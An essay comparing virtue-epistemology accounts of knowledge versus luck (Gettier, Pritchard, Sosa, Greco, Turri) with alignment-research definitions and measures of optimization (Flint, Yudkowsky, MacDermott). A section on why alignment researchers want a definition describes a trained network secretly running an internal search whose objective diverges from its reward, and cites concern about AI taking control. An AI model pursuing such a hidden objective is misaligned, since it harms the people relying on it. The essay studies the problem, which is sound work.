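# Competence and luck in theories of knowledge and in definitions of optimization

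## What the two debates are trying to define

A long-standing problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, is how to distinguish knowing something from merely being right about it. Virtue epistemologists answer that a person knows something when she believes the truth about it because of her own intellectual ability, and not by luck. A similar problem has come up in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend. Researchers there want to say when a system is optimizing, which roughly means steering things towards a particular outcome, and when the outcome merely came about. Both fields test proposed definitions largely by looking for counterexamples, such as cases that fit the wording but plainly aren't knowledge or optimization.

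### Edmund and the Ford

Most twentieth-century discussion of knowledge started from the definition that a person knows that something is so if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification requirement is meant to rule out lucky guesses. Someone who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

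Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. Duncan Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, retells one of Gettier's two cases with a believer called Edmund, who has excellent grounds for thinking that Jones owns a Ford. (In the original, Jones has owned one for as long as the believer can remember, and has just offered him a ride in one.) Edmund validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Smith is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Smith is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, and the one he is driving is a rental. But Smith, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Edmund's belief in the either-or statement is therefore both true and justified, but few philosophers would say that he knows it.

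Gettier's argument has two premises, which he stated before giving his cases. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that a person who is justified in believing something is also justified in believing whatever they validly deduce from it. Anyone who denies either premise can reject the counterexamples. Some philosophers deny the first and hold that only true beliefs can be justified, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* places them well outside the mainstream.

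The more popular response was to add a fourth condition. An obvious one is that the belief must not rest on a false belief, which handles Edmund's case but not that of James, another character in the Stanford entry. James looks across a park at what he takes to be a dog. It is a convincing robot, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. His belief that a dog is there is true, and he does not seem to have inferred it from any other belief. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that a counterexample can be built for any extra condition that a justified false belief could meet. The method is to start with a false belief that meets the condition, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance since.

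### Luck and ability

Pritchard finds two intuitions behind the debate about knowledge. One is that when a person knows something, she is not right merely by luck. The other is that she is right because of her cognitive ability. Pritchard argues that a belief can satisfy either intuition without the other, so a theory of knowledge needs a separate condition for each. The two are easily mistaken for a single idea because ability looks like the natural protection against luck.

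Philosophers have tried two main conditions to capture the intuition about luck. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Edmund's belief is not sensitive, because he would still have held it had Smith been visiting friends in Tarragona. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way in similar circumstances. Edmund's belief is not safe either, because Smith could easily have been in Tarragona.

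The following example shows the difference between sensitivity and safety. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. Surely he knows this. But his belief is insensitive, since he would have believed the same thing if the bag had stuck on the third floor. The belief is safe if the chute is sound. If the chute has a snag on which the bag could very easily have caught, the belief is not safe, and we are no longer inclined to say that Ernie knows. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their chief reason is that it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon.

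In the definition of safety, a belief could "easily" have been wrong if very little about the world would have had to change to make it wrong, however unlikely that change was. Pritchard's example is Lottie, who holds a ticket in a huge lottery and concludes from the odds alone that it has lost. She is right, and was very unlikely to be wrong, yet she doesn't seem to know. She would know if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard's explanation is that very little about the world would have to change for her ticket to be the winner.

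The phrase "formed in the same way" also matters. A man who reads 12 × 13 = 156 off a broken calculator that shows random numbers holds a belief that could not have been false, since arithmetic doesn't vary. But the same method could easily have given him a different, false belief, which makes his belief unsafe. It is harder to say how similar the circumstances have to be. Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge must be safe, thinks we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether her belief was safe. If he is right, safety doesn't help define knowledge, though it may still describe it.

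The *ability condition* requires that a success come from the agent's own reliable ability. For Pritchard, an ability is at least a disposition to form beliefs that is reliable and fits in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. On a loose reading, Edmund meets the condition, since he reasons well and his conclusion is true. Virtue epistemologists therefore read it more strictly, so that the ability has to explain the success. Ernest Sosa calls a performance "apt" if it succeeds because it is competent. Edmund's good reasoning explains why he holds the belief but not why it is true, which is due to Smith's travels. The stricter reading depends on the meaning of "because", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* reports that some critics complain nobody has properly explained it. The complaint seems fair.

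Philosophers also disagree about what luck is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* covers two relevant accounts. On the modal account, an event is lucky if it happened but could easily have failed to happen. On the lack-of-control account, it is lucky if it was beyond the agent's control. A lottery win is lucky on both accounts. Jennifer Lackey has argued against both. Her counterexample to the modal account is a person who buries treasure and another who finds it while digging in the same spot to put in a plant. Nothing could easily have stopped either of them, so the find was almost bound to happen, yet it still looks like luck. Defenders of the modal account reply that the digger was fortunate, which they distinguish from being lucky. Lackey's objection to the lack-of-control account is that sunrises are beyond anyone's control, yet no one thinks they are lucky.

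Philosophers still disagree about how to define luck. Jesse Hill (2026), in *An Account of Luck Fortune and Fate*, calls the existing accounts deeply flawed and builds a new one on the difference between events that depend on skill and events that don't. This may well be an improvement, but it would make the definitions circular for anyone who hoped to define skill as success without luck.

### Why alignment researchers want a definition

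Daniel Filan, a researcher whose test cases have shaped the discussion, describes the practical worry in the alignment debate. Suppose an engineer uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to select a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions. Without the engineer's knowledge, the network may itself be running a search, ranking possible actions by some measure of its own. So far, actions that rank highly on that measure have also earned high reward. In new conditions they may not, and the network may then steer the world towards outcomes nobody wanted. Filan would like a definition of optimization that a person could check by examining the program's workings without running it, since watching for dangerous behaviour would reveal the problem too late.

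This also explains why the field cares about the difference between optimization and accident. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes a strand of alignment research that worries AI systems might take control from people, and holds that the products of optimization should be treated separately from "mere accidents". The paper classes the danger as misdirected competence. Greater capability reduces the harm a system does by blundering, but makes matters worse if the system is steering towards the wrong outcome.

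Nobody has yet produced the definition that Filan asked for, but researchers can sometimes find the search by hand. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. It was rewarded for success and given no planning routine. Inside the network they found groups of units, which they call path channels, that become active on the squares where a box is going to move and encode the direction of the push. Other parts of the network extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prune the ones that run into walls. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

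The network's inner standard also differs a little from the reward used to train it. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't record a plan's length. (The network still tends to choose short routes, because a short path usually connects up first.) The mismatch is harmless here, but it is the kind of gap that worried Filan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents that optimize internally do exist, but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents are among them. They recognised a familiar planning method in a small network, which is a real advance but doesn't provide a general test. Someone who disputes whether a given mechanism is optimization would still need a definition to argue from.

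### Flint's definition and the square root of two

Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page by a research group that works on the theory of agents, treats optimization as a core concept of the field and adds that researchers don't agree on what it is, either formally or intuitively. One influential proposal comes from Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*. An *optimizing system*, in Flint's sense, is a whole physical system that tends to move towards a small set of states, the *target set*, from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin*, and that keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations, meaning disturbances along the way. The disturbances against which one judges it make up its *perturbation range*. ("Robust optimization" in operations research, the subject of works such as *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025), means choosing solutions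 that tolerate uncertain data and is a different subject.)

One of Flint's examples is builders putting up a house. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it, and the site still ends up matching the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion are a counterexample. They always come to rest, but moving one mid-roll changes where they stop, so they don't tend toward a small set of arrangements. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure is based on how improbable the final result was, whereas Flint considers whether the system would still have reached it if disturbed.

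Flint's simplest example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two. The program holds a current estimate, *x*, and tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This quantity is zero when x² = 2. The method is gradient descent: work out the slope at the current estimate, take a small step downhill, repeat. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each pass replaces x with

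x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x × [1 − 0.004(x² − 2)].

If x is positive and too small, the bracket is slightly more than 1 and x grows. If x is a little too large, the bracket is slightly less than 1 and x shrinks. Starting at 1, the estimate goes to 1.004, then 1.008. After about 1,300 passes, the slope is so close to zero that the program stops, at 1.41421356.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite x with 3 while the program is running. The next pass gives 2.916, the one after gives 2.840, and the estimate returns to the same answer as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were changed this way.

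Flint describes the basin as every number that the machine can represent, but the formula gives a smaller basin. The bracket reaches zero at x² = 252 (x ≈ 15.9), and beyond that point a step overshoots zero. It reaches −1 at x² = 502 (x ≈ 22.4), and beyond that each step lands further from zero than the last.

| Starting value | Next values | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | +1.414 |
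| 3 | 2.916, 2.840 | +1.414 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258 | −1.414 |
| 22 | −20.4, 13.5 | +1.414 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225 | nowhere: the values grow without limit |

Every starting estimate between 0 and about 15.9 reaches +1.414. A start at 16 ends at the negative root, −1.414, as does any negative start down to about −15.9. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. The slip doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint writes elsewhere in the essay that all basins are finite. But it does mean that this program is "robust to changes in the estimate" only if one specifies how large the changes may be. The program recovers if x is overwritten with 3, but not if it is overwritten with 30. It is even more sensitive to changes in other variables. With the step size changed from 0.001 to 1, an estimate of 1 goes to 5, then to −455, and never comes back.

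A review published beneath Flint's essay objects that the words about perturbations are redundant. The reviewer argues that Flint has defined what mathematicians call an attractor, and that a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction cannot, by definition, stop it from reaching the target. This is plainly right for the square-root program. The loop keeps no memory of earlier estimates, so overwriting x with 3 is the same as starting at 3. Whether a system counts as optimizing then depends on how large its basin is and on who decides how large it has to be.

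The table came from algebra on the update rule. This is very nearly what Filan wanted, which was to judge what the program does by reading it, but nobody can do that algebra for a large neural network.

Safety and the basin look alike. Calling Edmund's belief unsafe and calling the square-root program an optimizing system are both claims about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, and in both cases someone has to decide how different the circumstances may be. Neither Pritchard nor Flint draws this parallel, and it isn't perfect. The debugger changes the estimate but not the right answer, whereas sending Smith to Tarragona changes the right answer but not Edmund's belief. The ability condition also concerns a particular agent who deserves credit for being right, while Flint's definition applies to a whole system and, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out, leaves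 open which part is the agent and which is the environment. The cases have to test whether, despite these differences, theories of knowledge and definitions of optimization draw the line between competence and luck in the same place.

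## Ten heads in a row: an improbable result with no skill behind it

Two people each want a coin to land heads as often as possible. The first flips a fair coin ten times and happens to get ten heads. The second, who has practised for years and can make a coin land whichever way she likes, also gets ten heads. Only the second brought about her result, and a definition of optimization ought to explain why. But a well-known measure of optimization gives both people the same score.

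### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a *default distribution*, meaning the probability that each outcome would have if no optimization were taking place. To score an outcome, add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

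bits of optimization = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

Each extra bit means that a result at least as good was half as likely by default. Ten fair flips have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and only one is all heads, so ten heads score 10 bits. Ten sequences have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so nine heads score log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

| Heads in ten flips | Sequences at least as good | Bits |
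| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 176 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) builds a general framework on this formula. Altair calls the score of a single state its absolute optimization, and the difference between the scores of two states the relative optimization from one to the other. The ordering of states doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. For example, in an ordering that ranks lower positions as better, Altair counts a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater as optimization.

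The score does not depend on how the coins came to land as they did. Yudkowsky presents a high score as strong evidence of an optimizer, because the score measures how surprising the outcome would be without one. A commenter on his essay objects that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A result that chance rarely produces supports a rival explanation only if the rival would have produced it more often. If every real optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* optimization, even though chance produces one at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

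The objection is right, and its effect can be large. Suppose that one person in a million can always make a coin land heads. Such a person is 1,024 times more likely than anyone else to flip ten heads in a row, but the probability that a stranger who does so is skilled is still only about one in a thousand. After thirty heads in a row, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of skill.

A double-headed coin would also produce ten heads. Yudkowsky says we don't need to describe such a coin as wanting to land heads, because "it always lands heads" already covers everything. In his view, talk of optimization becomes useful when an observer can predict the final outcome but not the steps towards it. He gives a similar answer to the worry that any random-looking string of thirty flips scores 30 bits if someone declares afterwards that it was the target. Naming the target has to make the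 whole description of events shorter, and a target copied from the result doesn't. These conditions exclude the trick coin and the invented target, but not the lucky flipper, who announced a simple target in advance and hit it.

### Averaging over what usually happens

Matt MacDermott's post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) scores the action instead of the outcome. An action's expected bits are the average of Yudkowsky's score over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

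With three flips, three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences do at least as well. One head scores log₂(8/7), about 0.19, and no heads score 0. Someone flipping a fair coin therefore averages

(1/8 × 3) + (3/8 × 1) + (3/8 × 0.19) + (1/8 × 0) ≈ 0.82 bits,

while someone who always gets heads averages 3. With ten flips the averages are about 1.08 and 10. The lucky flipper and the skilled one now come apart, as they should.

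The fair flipper's average score is above zero, which is odd for a measure of optimization. No outcome scores below zero, so bad luck can't cancel out good luck. Altair notices a similar oddity in his own framework, where the middle-ranking state has one bit, and says he would rather it had none. The flipper's average is easy to correct by subtracting the average expected from chance.

It is harder to know what the action makes likely, because an estimate from a few runs still depends on luck even though the definition does not. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay proposes much the same average and gives the example of a machine that solves a puzzle with eight states. The best state is worth 3 bits and the second best 2. In three runs the machine reaches the second-best state twice and the best once, for an average of 7/3. But it may reach the best state 99.99% of the time and have been unlucky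 in these three runs, in which case its true average is almost 3.

The score also depends on when the flipping stops. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a measure based on a ranking of states does not specify when to inspect the state. If the lucky flipper continues and gets five heads in her next ten flips, she has 15 heads out of 20, and her score falls from 10 bits to about 5.6. The skilled flipper's score rises to 20 bits.

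### Where the default comes from

Averaging still requires a default distribution, and most of the critics' objections are to that distribution. Altair gives the example of a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. The default could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in the space containing both planets, or it could include only the outcomes that use up the rocket's fuel, or only the orbits that the rocket could reach from its launch site. Each choice gives the same flight a different score. Altair accepts this and says the score is relative to what one wants to measure against.

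The discussion beneath MacDermott's post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The robot scores 11 bits if the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, but 1 bit for the same work if the room's owner would have tidied it half the time anyway.

A critic in that discussion imagines two equally easy buttons to press, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more. Equally easy actions also score differently with the coins, since turning over the last tail when the other nine show heads adds about 3.5 bits, while turning one over when all ten show tails adds 0.0014. The critic would like a measure that reflects how hard a result is to bring about, so that getting a taco in a desert counts for more than getting one in Berkeley. A default distribution that made tacos rarer in deserts would do this, but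 the critic replies that finding the right default is then "the entire problem, basically".

The critic's other complaint is that probabilities describe what someone believes, whereas optimization should be a fact about the world. To an observer who knew everything, the actual outcome would have been certain, and nothing would count as optimized. Altair replies that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be *if no optimizer were present*. Learning about the robot makes the tidy room less surprising, but it doesn't change how surprising the room would have been without a robot. Altair also distinguishes the measure from the definition. Optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much of it happened, much as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

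This answers the complaint about the all-knowing observer but leaves open where the probabilities for the robotless room come from. Another participant suggests a controlled experiment in which the same messy room is set up twice, once with the robot and once without. That is sensible where it is possible, but a single comparison could mislead badly, because a run like the lucky flipper's can happen without an optimizer. The definition doesn't exclude her either, because if her coins began tails up, their state moved up the ordering.

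Formal work still starts from a default distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function that takes an initial probability distribution, a measure of value and an amount of power, and returns a new distribution. With no power, the function returns the initial distribution, which the definition takes as given, and as power increases, probability becomes more concentrated on high-value outcomes.

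### Looking for a better unit

Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott tries to account for this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between these numbers mean anything, so multiplying them all by ten or adding a hundred to each shouldn't change the score. The score also shouldn't depend much on incidental details such as the value of the worst outcome.

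One candidate measure takes the expected utility under the default, counted upwards from the worst outcome, and finds the fraction that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. If each head in three flips is worth one point, the fraction for three heads is a quarter, which gives 2 bits. MacDermott objects that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening could make the score as low as one likes. Under the formula as worded, however, adding such an outcome raises the score. An impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises it to 2.998 bits, and worse ones bring it ever closer to Yudkowsky's 3. The formula is still flawed, because an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score. A second candidate, which MacDermott derives from work by John Wentworth, fails because multiplying the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten.

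A follow-up post of August 2023, *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals*, reports that no measure can satisfy its full list of requirements. Part of the difficulty is choosing a unit. If the scale of the utilities is arbitrary, the score must take its unit from something else, and it will then depend on that choice. One suggestion, in a comment on the first post, is to count how many standard deviations a result lies above the default average. Ten heads would then score 3.2, and a fair flipper would average zero, but some default distributions have no finite standard deviation. Another suggestion sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the default average at 0, which works only if there is a limit to how good outcomes can get.

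MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. They allow for any level of competence, from random to perfect, and calculate the score using the level that best fits the system's choices. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the fitted level of competence adjusts to compensate. In their example, a mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69 (one bit, expressed in natural logarithms).

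If we treat each coin landing as a choice, this measure gives the fair flipper 0 bits and the skilled flipper 10. It also gives 10 bits to someone who wants heads and always gets tails, which the authors accept because such consistent failure is no accident either. An estimate based only on the lucky run would still be 10 bits.

There is still a default, but it is now random choice among actions instead of a distribution over outcomes. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world. Scores fell as the goal became easier to reach, even though every program pursued it perfectly. They explain this by saying that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization, and add that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

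In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse seeking the black hole behaves no differently from one wandering at random. They conclude, partly from cases like this and partly from the many ways of describing any goal, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The black hole case supports only the weaker conclusion that behaviour can't reveal a goal when every action leads to it. Examining the mouse's brain might still reveal the goal.

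### Mathema and Lottie

In the theory of knowledge, the closest counterpart to the lucky flipper is the man with the broken calculator, whom Pritchard calls Mathema. Suppose the calculator shows a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Its chance of showing 156 for 12 × 13 is one in a thousand, so Mathema's success scores just under 10 bits, almost as much as ten heads. The broken calculator's expected score is about 0.01 bits, against nearly 10 for a working one, so averaging reveals the lack of skill here too.

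The safety condition, which also covers the calculator's other possible answers, leads to the same conclusion, as does the ability condition. Pritchard says Mathema is right because the display happened to be correct, not because of any cognitive ability. Neither Pritchard nor MacDermott compares the two debates, but their tests give the same result in this case.

Lottie held one of ten million lottery tickets and correctly believed, based on the odds, that hers would lose. Her belief had a 99.99999% chance of being true, yet it wasn't knowledge. If the default is that her ticket has its ordinary chance of losing, being right about it scores about 0.00000014 bits, which seems correct for someone who didn't know.

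But Lottie would score no higher if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, and then she *would* know. If the newspaper misprints one result in 100,000, a reader who trusts it is right slightly less often than one who relies on the odds, so the method that gives knowledge scores slightly lower on average.

Pritchard's explanation is that very little would have to change for Lottie's ticket to win. This separates the two methods only if an error by the newspaper would take a bigger change, and it may not, since a misprint may need only a slip of the finger. The ability condition alone may not settle the case either, because Lottie reasons well about the odds and her reasoning has something to do with her being right.

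An optimization score can also fail to reflect skill when someone works hard for a result that was likely anyway. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads. Similarly, someone who wants at least one tail among ten coins scores 0.0014 bits whether she flips them carelessly and succeeds or places one tails up and guards it. Averaging over repeated attempts barely separates the two methods, because careless flipping works 1,023 times in 1,024.

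Improbability measures how far a result departs from what we would expect by chance. When success is rare, it is useful evidence of competence, provided that a competent agent would have succeeded more often. But it is a poor measure of competence itself, because a competent agent may be making sure of something that would probably have happened without her. Checking the newspaper barely raises Lottie's chance of being right about her ticket, yet it is how she would come to know that she had lost.

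## An archer's shot blown off course and back: luck between skill and success

Luck can decide the outcome even when a person has skill and uses it. In *Knowing Full Well*, Sosa (2010) describes an archer who shoots well at a target. A gust of wind blows the arrow far enough off course to miss, but a second gust happens to blow it back, and it hits the bull's-eye.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa assesses the shot in three ways. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. The shot with the two gusts is accurate and adroit but not apt.

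In an earlier article of the same name, Sosa (2008) explains that the shot is skilful, even though the wind set it heading for a miss, because the arrow left the bow with an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. The archer's part ends when the arrow leaves the bow, but whether the shot is apt depends on what happens to the arrow afterwards.

Sosa treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth. It is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because she formed it competently. For Sosa, knowledge at its basic level is apt belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of a competence as a disposition seated in the agent that would make success at least highly likely in normal conditions. According to Berit Brogaard's *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*,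 competence in sight requires working eyes, a person who is awake and sober, and decent light with nothing in the way.

A performance can be apt despite some kinds of luck. Sosa describes a hunter who has been drinking and takes a foolish shot in stormy weather. He is just sober enough to shoot competently, the wind happens to drop, and he hits. The shot is apt, though taking it was bad judgment. The hunter was lucky to get the conditions his skill needed, but his skill then produced the hit. The archer's luck came later, between her skillful shot and the hit. Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, distinguishes this *intervening luck* from *environmental luck*, the luck of being in the one spot where an ability works when it would fail in many spots nearby.

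Sosa applies the scheme to things as well as people, and says that thermostats, hearts, bridges and puppets can all perform well or badly. A bridge may survive a storm because it is strong and well made, or only because the storm died down at the last minute after destroying other structures. We credit the bridge only in the first case. Sosa also says that thermostats and hearts have aims but lack motivation, since a heart has no reasons of its own for beating. He thinks it would be a stretch to call a puppet an agent. So we can ask whether a success was apt even if nothing with a mind produced it. The question also makes sense for a computer program, although Sosa doesn't discuss programs that search for solutions.

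### A shepherd and a rock

Georgi Gardiner's *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* retells an example with the same structure as the archer's shot. Roddy, a shepherd with keen eyesight, looks across a field in good light, sees what looks like a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in that part of the field. He is looking at a sheep-shaped rock, but a real sheep is grazing out of sight behind it, so his belief is true.

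The rock corresponds to the gust that blows the shot off course, and the hidden sheep to the gust that brings it back. Roddy's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, so on Sosa's account he doesn't know that there is a sheep there. Gardiner points out two defects in the belief: it could easily have been false, and its truth has no proper connection with Roddy's abilities. Pritchard adds a separate condition against luck to deal with the first defect, while Sosa hopes to explain Roddy's lack of knowledge by the second alone.

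Roddy's eyesight, like Edmund's reasoning about the Ford, explains why he has the belief but not why it is true. John Turri's *Manifest Failure* compares this to a carpenter's skill, which may explain why an abandoned house exists but not why it is abandoned.

But the archer's ability does seem to contribute to her success. If she had shot clumsily and the same two gusts had blown, the arrow would probably have landed in the grass, so her skill was one of the causes of the hit. If "accurate because adroit" only meant that skill was among the causes, the shot would be apt after all. Sosa's account therefore needs a stricter sense of "because", and virtue epistemologists have developed two.

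### Ability as the salient explanation

John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, holds that a person knows something when her ability is *salient* in the explanation of why she believes the truth. Every event has many causes, but we usually cite only one or two when we explain it. Gardiner illustrates this with a factory fire. The fire needed both oxygen and a spark, but we blame the spark because sparks are unusual in the factory. In a laboratory where sparks are normal and oxygen is not, we would blame the oxygen. Which cause we pick also depends on our interests. After a car crash, a traffic officer may blame the driver's speed and a road planner the design of the road, because each looks for a cause they can control.

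Greco thinks that when a person believes something true, her abilities are by default the salient explanation of why she is right, because we depend on one another for information and want to know who is reliable. Something abnormal can displace them. A sheep hidden behind a sheep-shaped rock is abnormal, so the hidden sheep, rather than Roddy's abilities, becomes the salient explanation of why he is right. The gusts likewise replace the archer's skill as the salient explanation of why the shot hits.

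Gardiner argues that whether a person's ability is salient often doesn't match whether they have knowledge. Martin, an average mathematics student, works out 13 × 13 on a calculator. He knows the answer, but his ability hardly stands out, since almost anyone could have pressed the keys. Greco can reply that Martin's ability is salient by default. But if calculators were a recent invention, the calculator would be the unusual part of the story and should be salient instead of Martin's ability, yet he would still know the answer.

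In the opposite case, Maud, an expert mathematician, spends months alone on a hard problem and arrives at a correct solution. Her ability dominates any explanation of her success, but she might well have made a mistake, and it isn't clear that she knows the solution is right until other people check it. Each successful check strengthens her claim to know and makes her own ability less prominent in the explanation.

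Greco admits that we have "no precise or systematic understanding of the rules governing explanatory salience". Fairweather and Montemayor, in *Epistemic Dexterity*, object that practical interests partly determine what is salient, which seems to me a more serious problem for him. A coach and a meteorologist might explain the archer's hit differently, but it would be strange if the shot were apt for one and not the other. A critic of Yudkowsky's measure made a similar complaint about its reliance on probabilities.

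### Ability that shows itself in the success

Turri's alternative starts from two accidents. In one, a baby knocks a glass of orange juice off a table and it breaks. In the other, a dinner guest knocks over a glass carafe, and someone catches it before it hits the floor because they know glass is fragile. Both outcomes occur because of fragility, but only the breaking *manifests* it.

A microwave oven that boils water by accident is a closer match to the archer. Normally the oven's waves boil a cup of water. Suppose instead that they set fire to a badly insulated wire, the fire disables the part that produces the waves, and the flames spread and boil the water. The oven started the process that boiled the water, but the boiling doesn't manifest the oven's power to boil water. As with the archer, bad luck stopped the normal process and good luck produced the usual result anyway.

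Turri proposes that a person knows something when her having a true belief manifests her competence. He calls such a belief "adept", and uses "apt" for a belief that is true, in any sense at all, because it is competent. He needs the distinction for cases like this one. Sherlock Holmes knows that a Dr Hubble committed a murder, and sees that Watson's careful study of the footprints will lead him to conclude, mistakenly, that the murderer limps. Impressed by Watson's competence, Holmes slips away and kicks Hubble so hard that he limps permanently. Watson's belief that the murderer has a limp is now true because he was competent, but he still doesn't know it. In *Knowing Full Well*, Sosa also defines an apt belief as one whose truth manifests competence, so by then the two agree in substance.

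One could object that "manifests" is as unclear as the "because" it was meant to explain. Turri replies by treating manifestation as basic. In a later essay, *Knowledge as Achievement, More or Less*, he says that we almost certainly cannot give a general rule for when an outcome manifests a disposition, but that we can tell fairly easily case by case. Pritchard notes that Sosa's earlier book on the subject leaves "because of" unexplained, and reports that in conversation Sosa rejected Greco's reading and appealed to the idea of a power. On this view, the archer's skill is a power in the way that fragility is, and a hit can be an exercise of it.

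Turri's reply is reasonable, since people do agree about the carafe and the microwave, and philosophers use many concepts they can't define. But the agreement depends on a shared sense of what is normal. Suppose that on one archery range every gust is followed by an equal gust from the other side, and the archers there have learned to ignore the wind. The same two gusts now look like ordinary shooting conditions, and the hit looks like a display of skill. If we treat manifestation as basic, we still don't know how regular the wind must be before it stops being an intervention. This approach is also of little use to someone like Filan, who wants a test that works on an unfamiliar program, where nobody has learned what is normal.

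Hetherington (2012) objects that requiring manifestation makes knowledge infallible, whereas Gettier's problem was about kinds of knowledge that allow for error. The objection seems too strong. If the truth of a belief manifests competence, then the belief is certainly true, but the competence may still fail on other occasions. Turri's examples include an unreliable lighter that does light a candle, a baby's first two steps, and the baseball player Ted Williams, who at his best got a hit about four times in ten. Each success can manifest an ability that usually fails. Turri then asks why knowledge should require a reliable ability if other achievements don't.

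### Two runs of the square-root program

Flint's square-root program, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate until it settles at 1.41421356, could provide a similar case. Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 3 in two runs. In one, the loop corrects the estimate to 1.41421356 after about 1,280 passes. In the other, the loop freezes at 3, and a memory error happens to change the estimate to 1.41421356. Both runs end in the target set, but only the first succeeds because of the program.

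Flint's definition doesn't separate skilled successes from lucky ones, because it classifies systems by what they tend to do, and a single run is only one path. The computer running this program tends to reach the answer, and one lucky recovery from a frozen loop doesn't change that tendency. Flint was asking which physical systems optimize, so this isn't a mistake, but it leaves unanswered the question virtue epistemologists ask about every true belief, which is whether that particular success came from competence. Even if the archer is the best in the world, her record doesn't make the shot with the two gusts apt. Ted Williams usually failed to get a hit, but the hits he did get came from his skill.

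The judgment about the system is more useful for predicting what a program will do next. But to infer a program's abilities from its past successes, one has to know which of those successes the program produced. Otherwise one would count the frozen run as evidence of ability.

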